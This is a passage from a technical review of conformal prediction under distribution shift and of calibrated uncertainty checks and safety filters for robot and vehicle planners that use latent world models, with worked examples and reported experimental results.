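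Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent, because if the calibration energies happen to be low, every new p-value will tend to be low too. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works on average over calibration sets. Their proof assumes that the familiar test inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data, so it does not cover consecutive video frames.

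The size of the calibration set matters even more here. With 99 scores, no p-value can be below 0.01, so k must be at least 100, and the procedure flags either at least 100 of the 1,000 scans or none. With 9,999 scores, it can flag a single extreme scan.

Some other standard procedures fail, including Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a whole batch is familiar. Bates and colleagues show that when there are three times as many test inputs as calibration scores, it raises a false alarm for about 20.5% of familiar batches instead of the intended 5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 70%. They derive a corrected threshold that restores the 5% rate when the samples are large.

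### When the data change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, which affects outlier tests and label sets differently. In an outlier test, the p-value tests whether an input is exchangeable with the calibration data, so a violation is what the test is meant to detect. The false alarm guarantee still holds for familiar inputs, but the test is not guaranteed to flag unfamiliar ones. With label sets, the 95% coverage guarantee no longer applies to unfamiliar inputs, where users would most want it.

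Harmless changes can also raise the false alarm rate above 5%, for example if winter light increases the energies of ordinary road scenes and the threshold was set on summer data.

Tibshirani and colleagues measured the loss of coverage on 1,503 recordings of airfoil noise. They built intervals meant to contain the true noise level 90% of the time. Coverage was 90.2% on test data from the same source, but fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to favor certain frequencies and shapes.

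### Reweighting the calibration data

Their correction gives each calibration score a weight, w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), which measures how much more common such an input is now than in the calibration data. For a 5% error rate, the threshold is the score at which the weights, added from the lowest score upward, reach 95% of the total. The total includes the new input's weight.

For example, suppose 80 of 100 calibration images show daylight and 20 show night, but the camera now records equal numbers of each. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for day and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for night. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted sample is only as informative as about 64 equally weighted images, so the threshold is less precise.

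On the airfoil data, the true weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, and estimated weights gave 91.0%. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and using its odds. This requires a large sample of new inputs, but not their labels. Two energy models could also supply the weights, as exp(E_old − E_new), if both energies were accurate up to an additive constant. Neither partition function would be needed, because a constant factor in the weights cancels.

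The method assumes that the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes similar weights for label shift, where classes become more or less common but look the same as before. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers cases where new inputs depend on earlier data, as when a system chooses what to measure next.

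New inputs must also be of a kind that could have occurred in the calibration data. For any other input, p_old is zero, so the weight and the threshold are both infinite. A label set then contains every label, and an outlier alarm never goes off. With 99 calibration scores whose weights average 1, an input that is only six times as common as before also gets an infinite threshold, because it makes up more than 5% of the total weight. In the airfoil experiment, one kind of classifier sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, and Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap its estimates to avoid infinite weights.

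Using these weights for an alarm is also somewhat circular, because the ratio p_new/p_old is the likelihood ratio, which is already the best possible score for detecting inputs from the new source. An engineer who knew this ratio for the unfamiliar inputs would not need the energy. Weighting is therefore more useful when the change is harmless, such as the move from summer to winter, and the alarm should treat the new conditions as normal.

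### Giving more weight to similar data

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not require the likelihood ratio. The engineer chooses fixed weights w_i between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, with higher weights for calibration points that probably resemble the present, such as recent ones. For independent data, coverage falls short of its target by at most

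2 × Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration point i and the new input, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions.

Suppose 50 calibration images are old, with a distance of 0.2, and 49 are recent, with a distance of 0.01. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 21 percentage points, from 95% to 74%. Giving the old images a weight of zero reduces the maximum loss to 2 points. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of intervals that favored recent data stayed close to it.

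The engineer needs only a rough idea of which data resemble the present, and loses no coverage if nothing has changed. But calculating the bound on lost coverage requires knowing the distances. For an entirely new kind of input, every distance is 1 and the bound is too large to be useful. If all the weights are zero, the bound is also zero, but only because every prediction set then contains every possible answer.

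Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger bound that depends only on how the distribution of the scores changes. If an encoder discards color, a change in the scene's color does not affect the scores, so the false alarm rate stays the same and the alarm cannot detect the change.

### Updating the threshold from feedback

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the threshold as the results come in. At each step t, the system uses a working error rate α_t, and then updates it:

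α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The error term err_t is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it. With a target α of 5% and a step size γ of 0.005, one miss lowers the working rate from 5% to 4.525%, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises the rate by 0.025 percentage points, so 19 successes offset one miss.

Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target however the data change. With these settings, it differs from the target by at most about 191/T after T steps. This bound is 1.9 percentage points after 10,000 steps but 19 points after 1,000, so the guarantee offers little protection in the first minutes after a sudden change. It also does not ensure that the prediction sets are useful, because a method could meet the target by returning a set of every label 95% of the time and an empty set the rest of the time.

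Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. It stayed near its 90% coverage target on all of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed error rate failed. With a larger step size, the method reacts faster but its sets fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a successor that adapts to changes in the size of the shift without needing that size in advance.

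The method needs the right answer after every prediction. Stock prices provide it within a day, but a radiologist's diagnosis may take weeks to confirm, and a self-driving car's error may become clear only after a crash. For an outlier alarm, someone would have to check which inputs were familiar. If the system skipped this check and counted every alarm as false, a surge of unfamiliar inputs would raise the threshold until only 5% of all inputs set off the alarm, and most of the unfamiliar ones would go undetected.

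## Uncertainty checks when a latent world model plans actions

A planner uses a world model to predict the cost of many possible plans, then carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost. This makes planning the hardest case for an uncertainty check, because the model has often underestimated the cost of the chosen plan. An error bound that holds for 95% of ordinary plans can fail for most of the chosen ones. Even so, several systems from 2025 and 2026 prevent many accidents, mostly in simulation. The one with the best safety record bounds errors in physical position and does not use the energy.

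### Why planners select the model's errors

Suppose a robot compares 100 plans that all have a true cost of 10. Its predicted costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which is typically about 7.5, or 2.5 standard deviations too low, even though each prediction is right on average. *SAFER* (2026), which applies world models to planning for driverless cars, identifies this as the optimizer's curse, a term from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

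The choice does no harm here because all the plans are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomized experiments, distinguishes between the loss caused by a bad choice and the error in the winner's estimated value. A safety margin based on the predicted cost is subject to this error even when the choice causes no loss.

A planner that picks the lowest predicted cost is likely to choose badly when some plans are less familiar than others. Suppose each of the 100 plans has a true cost of 10. For the 95 that resemble the training data, errors in predicted cost have a standard deviation of 0.1, and for the 5 unfamiliar ones, the standard deviation is 1. The lowest predicted cost among the familiar plans is about 9.75. About 92% of the time, at least one unfamiliar plan has a lower predicted cost, so the planner chooses an unfamiliar plan even though these are only 5% of the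 candidates. Nothing in the predicted costs favors the unfamiliar plans that are actually good.

*CriticJEPA* (2026) compares this effect to adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a classifier. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) argues that the effect does not depend on the search method. An experiment in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) is consistent with that. Planners that follow gradients and planners that sample at random all overestimated the return of their plans by about the same amount (2.05 to 2.19 for ten-step plans). However, part of the predicted return came from a value function trained to be optimistic, so these figures do not isolate the effect of selection.

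Choosing among plans also makes error bounds less reliable. If a bound allows for underestimates of up to 1.64 standard deviations, each plan has a 5% chance of exceeding it. With 100 independent plans, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. In the example with equally good plans, the planner picks the plan with the largest underestimate, so the bound fails for the chosen plan 99.4% of the time.

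Real candidate plans resemble one another, so their errors are correlated and the problem is usually milder. To get a bound that holds for all 100 plans at once, whatever the correlation, an engineer could allow each plan an error rate of 0.05%. Split conformal prediction would then require at least 1,999 calibration scores from plans that resemble the candidates.

### Lower prediction error does not guarantee better plans

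Suppose the best plan has a true cost of 5 and a predicted cost of 6, while another plan has a true cost of 9 and a predicted cost of 5.5. The planner picks the second plan, for a loss of 9 − 5 = 4. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss cannot exceed the overestimate for the best plan plus the largest underestimate for any plan, here 1 + 3.5 = 4.5. The paper calls a bad plan with a low predicted cost a hole. The usual validation error is a poor measure of holes because it is an average over recorded data, which may contain no such plan.

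The paper tested small JEPA world models on two simulated tasks. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation error and planning success was 0.024. A measure of how well the predictions matched reality in states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62 with planning success. Three models for pushing a T-shaped block to a target had validation errors between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates were 78%, 84% and 92%. The paper concludes that the correlation between validation error and planning success must tend to zero. This goes too far, because the lack of a guaranteed bound does not rule out a correlation in practice.

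Some of the spread in success may also be noise. In Cheung and He (2026), *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, an unchanged model scored between 84% and 96% on the same block task, depending only on the planner's random seed. Cheung and He continued training LeWorldModel, a JEPA for control, and measured its one-step error in physical units. On the block task, the first extra epoch cut the error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 percentage points. Over the next four epochs the error fell by another 11%, but across 15 checkpoints its correlation with success was −0.01. On a two-room navigation task, the error fell by 93% and success changed by −0.7 points (interval −4.2 to +3.1).

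The flat part of the block experiment covers a narrow range of errors, so it does not show that prediction error never matters. Cheung and He also found that the planner did better from familiar starting points. Before the extra training, it succeeded in 80% of trials that started where training data were sparse and in 100% of those that started where data were plentiful. One-step errors were also larger in the sparse regions.

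One reason for the weak link is that a planner has to rank plans, and much of the prediction error is common to all of them. Suppose three plans would end at positions 1, 2 and 3, and the goal is at 10. Predictions of 3, 4 and 5 rank the plans correctly despite a mean squared error of 4, while predictions of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6 reverse the ranking with an error of only 1.3.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both the error common to all plans and the differences in error between plans, using 300 plans from each of 256 starting states, in four tasks and with four kinds of model. The common error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but in 6 of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking and the selected plans more than correcting the common error did. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the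 common error helped more on two tasks, so neither correction is always better.

Even perfect predictions would not always be enough for good planning. On a task with a two-jointed arm, replacing LeWorldModel's predicted embeddings with the embeddings of the real outcomes raised the rank correlation between embedding distance and physical distance to the goal from 0.46 to 0.98. On a task of moving a cube, the correlation stayed near zero with both sets of embeddings, so embedding distance was the wrong planning objective.

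These results matter for monitoring because a JEPA's validation error is its average energy on recorded data, and a low average is not evidence that the plans a planner selects will work.

### JEPA-Shield: bounds on physical motion

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, built a planner in November 2026 that checks plans in physical space. Its tasks are parking a car and parking a tractor with a trailer, using images from above. The vehicle must not hit anything or leave the lot, and the trailer must not fold against the tractor (jackknifing). The method has eight steps:

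1. Train LeWorldModel on about 12,000 to 13,000 recorded episodes and freeze it.
2. Train a decoder that converts predicted embeddings into the vehicle's future positions and headings.
3. Train another decoder that marks the unsafe areas in the current image.
4. On 1,000 held-out trajectories, compare predicted with actual motion. Divide each error by the largest training error for the same coordinate and time step, and keep the largest ratio from each trajectory. The 951st smallest of these ratios is the conformal bound.
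5. Draw a tube around each planned path that is as wide as the bound, and require every position in the tube to be safe.
6. Keep the early actions of a plan only if the vehicle could still make a safe stop after them. Stopping is the backup maneuver.
7. Apply this check to hundreds of sampled plans, average the results with more weight on lower costs, and repeat several times. Check the final average too, because passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right can average to driving into it.
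8. Carry out the first 0.2 seconds of the plan, take a new image and plan again.

If the bound is 0.8 and the largest training error in position two seconds ahead was 0.5 meters, the tube extends 0.4 meters to each side at that point. Because each trajectory contributes its worst error, one bound covers the whole path at once. Heading errors matter most for the trailer, because an error of 5 degrees moves the far end of a 10-meter trailer sideways by about 0.9 meters.

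The table gives the share of successful runs, with 96 runs per task. In the last row, the planner has no such check but penalizes plans that a learned predictor forecasts will end in a collision.

| Planner | Car | Tractor-trailer | Car, realistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Without the conformal bound | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Without the safety check | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
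| Penalty for predicted collisions | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

On the tractor-trailer task, the safety check raised success from 60.4% to 82.3% and cut unsafe runs from 34.4% to none. The full system had no violations in its 288 runs, and it failed only when a run ended without parking. Removing only the conformal bound brought some violations back on the first two tasks. With the penalty, 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of the planner's runs were unsafe, so a learned warning gave poor protection when the planner could weigh it against other objectives.

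With no violations in 96 runs per task, the true violation rate for each task could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If all three tasks have the same rate, pooling their runs lowers this limit to about 1%. Either rate would be high for a vehicle that parks every day.

The formal guarantee also covers only a single plan, which has at least a 95% chance of meeting the constraints if the vehicle carries it out without replanning. But the system replans every 0.2 seconds, so a 25-second run involves about 125 plans, and a 5% risk for each would leave no useful guarantee for the whole run. The clean record is probably due more to wide margins, frequent new images and the option of stopping.

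Kim and colleagues acknowledge the selection problem, writing that the guarantee is "not simultaneous over all candidates examined by the planner". For the tractor-trailer, the planner examines 640 candidates in each of six rounds, or 3,840 per plan. The guarantee covers the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration plans, which came from the recorded actions of experts and controllers. It also covers only errors in motion, so a path through an obstacle can pass the check if the decoder in step 3 misses that obstacle.

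### Pixels to Proofs: bounds on embeddings

JEPA-Shield needs physical coordinates for training, which are hard to define for something like a rope. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, published in June 2026, set their bounds in the embedding space of a JEPA instead. They calibrate three quantities:

- the error of one-step predictions, relative to a covariance that a separate network predicts for each state and action
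- the distance of an embedding from the center of the familiar ones, adjusted for the spread in each direction
- the score of a classifier that recognizes forbidden states from their embeddings

The planner carries the one-step errors forward to build a tube of possible embeddings, and it plans how to correct deviations. The whole tube must stay within both the familiar region and the region the classifier labels safe. To keep the risk over a ten-step plan at 5%, the method allows a 0.5% risk at each step, which requires at least 199 calibration transitions.

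The table gives the share of runs that broke no constraint, with about 35 runs per task.

| Planner | Arm with a joint limit | Cube with a height limit | Rope with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Classifier only | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| Classifier and familiar region | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Full method | 100% | 94% | 100% |

Adding the familiar region, an out-of-distribution check on the embeddings, to the classifier made little difference. Results on the cube and rope tasks changed by two or three runs each, in opposite directions. The large gain came with the error tube. Even with no violations in 35 runs, the true violation rate could still be about 8%.

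The paper proves that the embeddings stay inside the tube with the chosen probability if prediction errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues try to make this assumption plausible by calibrating on runs with varied starts and goals. The proof does not cover mistakes by the classifier, and a tube in embedding space cannot protect against a hazard if the encoder discards the information about it.

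### Treating disagreement as a hazard

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrate the disagreement within an ensemble of predictors. Their safety filter works with Dreamer's world model, which is not a JEPA. They count a prediction with too much disagreement as a failure, as they do a prediction that a block will fall. They train a value function to estimate whether the robot can still avoid every failure from a given state, and a fallback policy that tries to avoid them. When the value after a proposed action is too low, the filter substitutes the fallback action. The robot can therefore turn back before it reaches an unfamiliar state, whereas an ordinary alarm would go off only once it got there.

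The ensemble's disagreement depends on both the current embedding and the action. Including the action matters because, as Berger and colleagues found, a model's predictions can drift back to familiar embeddings after an unfamiliar action. In a simulated driving test, a filter based on the density of embeddings alone detected 56% of the unsafe states. Using the density of embeddings and actions together raised this to 87%, and using ensemble disagreement raised it to 95%. The threshold mattered just as much, since raising it by 0.3 lowered the ensemble's detection rate to 43%.

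In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and epistemic disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

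Adding disagreement prevents a third of the failures that remain with the simpler filter, but one run in five still fails. The measure in the last row, which mixes in aleatoric uncertainty, prevents about as many failures but leaves far more runs unfinished. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore mainly helped the robot finish more runs.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold on familiar trajectories, so their guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hazards. They note that the model can still mispredict a familiar transition, and that the guarantee covers the detector but not the whole filter.

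### How often a filter refuses safe actions

An engineer with examples of unsafe actions can instead limit missed hazards. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calibrated a classifier's score on 598 held-out unsafe actions so that the filter would accept about 2% of such actions. The task was to steer a ball through a maze in which a block appeared at a random place. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked.

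The comparison covers three sources of embeddings: a JEPA world model trained without safety labels, the same model trained with them, and a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The last two columns come from runs with a planner.

| Embedding | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions involving the block accepted | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact with the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
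| World model | 30% | 15% | 39% | 3% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% | 1% |
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 11% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of the unsafe actions overall, as intended. But the world model's filter accepted 15% of the unsafe actions that involved the block, because the model's embeddings contained almost no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, this filter never distinguished the safe scene from the unsafe one. The separate encoder's filter, given the same images, did so in 86% of the pairs.

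Like the encoder that discards a sheet of ice, the world model loses information needed to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Calibration cannot restore that information, so the filter has to meet its target by refusing safe actions that look the same as unsafe ones. Mootz and colleagues measured this problem by grouping similar embeddings and actions into cells. With the world model, about 96% of the safe actions shared a cell with an unsafe one, compared with about 45% for the separate encoder. A filter that made one decision per cell would have to refuse all of those safe actions to catch every unsafe one in the data.

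Although the separate encoder's filter did better in some respects, 6% of its runs ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two and 37% without a filter. The calibration used random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to actions that a planner proposes for future work.

### Adjusting the margin when predictions fail

All these thresholds stay fixed during operation, so they can be wrong if the world changes. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) calibrates surprise while the robot is running. It uses the adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès, which needs the right answer after every prediction. A world model gets this from the next image.

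The filter calculates a radius from recent prediction errors, then uses the lowest safety value among all embeddings within that radius of the next predicted embedding. If the predicted embedding has a value of 0.3 but another within the radius has a value of −0.1, the filter intervenes. When predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter intervenes less. Held-out trajectories determine a maximum radius, which the filter also uses at the start, before the robot has collected any errors.

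In one simulation, a car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, because all its members had learned the normal motion and made the same mistake. Surprise rose as soon as the car entered the patch, and the adaptive filter steered the car away from the obstacle. The world model was again Dreamer's, but a JEPA's energy is the same kind of error as surprise.

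Cao and Bansal tested several filters on a real robot arm tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. They replayed recorded runs under the filters, for 480 runs in all. When the camera images arrived late, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing runs as theirs. A filter based on disagreement worked better when the change was an unfamiliar action. It also led to the fewest failures in a simulated task with artificial model errors, but it often stalled the robot.

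The formal guarantee is weak. With the settings for the real robot, it covers at least 75% of trajectories, and even in those it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps in the run. For ten seconds at 15 steps per second, this is about 56%. The method is also reactive. Surprise can rise only once the car is on the slippery patch, so the method helps only if there is still time to recover.

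### Calibrating on the plans that a planner chooses

The five methods differ in what they calibrate and on which data:

| Method | Calibrated quantity | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Error in position and heading | Recorded actions of experts and controllers |
| Nath and colleagues | One-step embedding error, distance from familiar embeddings, classifier score | Held-out transitions and labeled images |
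| Seo and colleagues | Ensemble disagreement | Held-out familiar trajectories |
| Mootz and colleagues | Classifier score | Random actions that proved unsafe |
| Cao and Bansal | Surprise | Errors during operation and held-out trajectories |

Only Cao and Bansal calibrate the energy of a transition directly. The strongest result, no violations in 288 runs, comes from calibrating physical error. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, but calibrating physical error has a clear advantage because an engineer can compare a bound of 0.4 meters with the distance to a wall. Using a bound on embeddings requires another learned model to determine what is safe. However, calibrating physical error requires physical measurements for both training and calibration.

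Selection remains a problem even after physical error is calibrated. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* warns that coverage can be far below its nominal rate for cases selected by a rule that depends on the data. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) corrects for this by comparing a selected case only with calibration cases that remain exchangeable with it after selection.

A planner can also make bad choices less likely by adding a larger margin to the predicted costs of unfamiliar plans. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024) divides states and actions into regions and calibrates a separate bound for each. In the example with 95 familiar and 5 unfamiliar plans, adding 1.64 standard deviations to each predicted cost raises it by 0.16 for familiar plans and 1.64 for unfamiliar ones. The chance of choosing an unfamiliar plan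 then falls from 92% to about 19%. But setting the larger margin requires calibration data from the unfamiliar region, where data are scarce.

The most direct remedy is to calibrate on the planner's own choices. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) runs the complete planner on each calibration drive and compares the selected trajectory's predicted clearance with its actual clearance, so the errors include the effect of selection. It uses only the worst error from each drive, because successive plans in one drive are not independent. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) similarly treats each whole planning problem as one calibration example and widens the safety margins by the calibrated gap between predicted and real trajectories.

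This calibration applies to only one planner. In the example with equally good plans, if an engineer increases the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000, the expected underestimate grows from 2.5 to about 3.2 standard deviations, even though the world model is the same. The old bound would then be too narrow, and the engineer would have to calibrate again.
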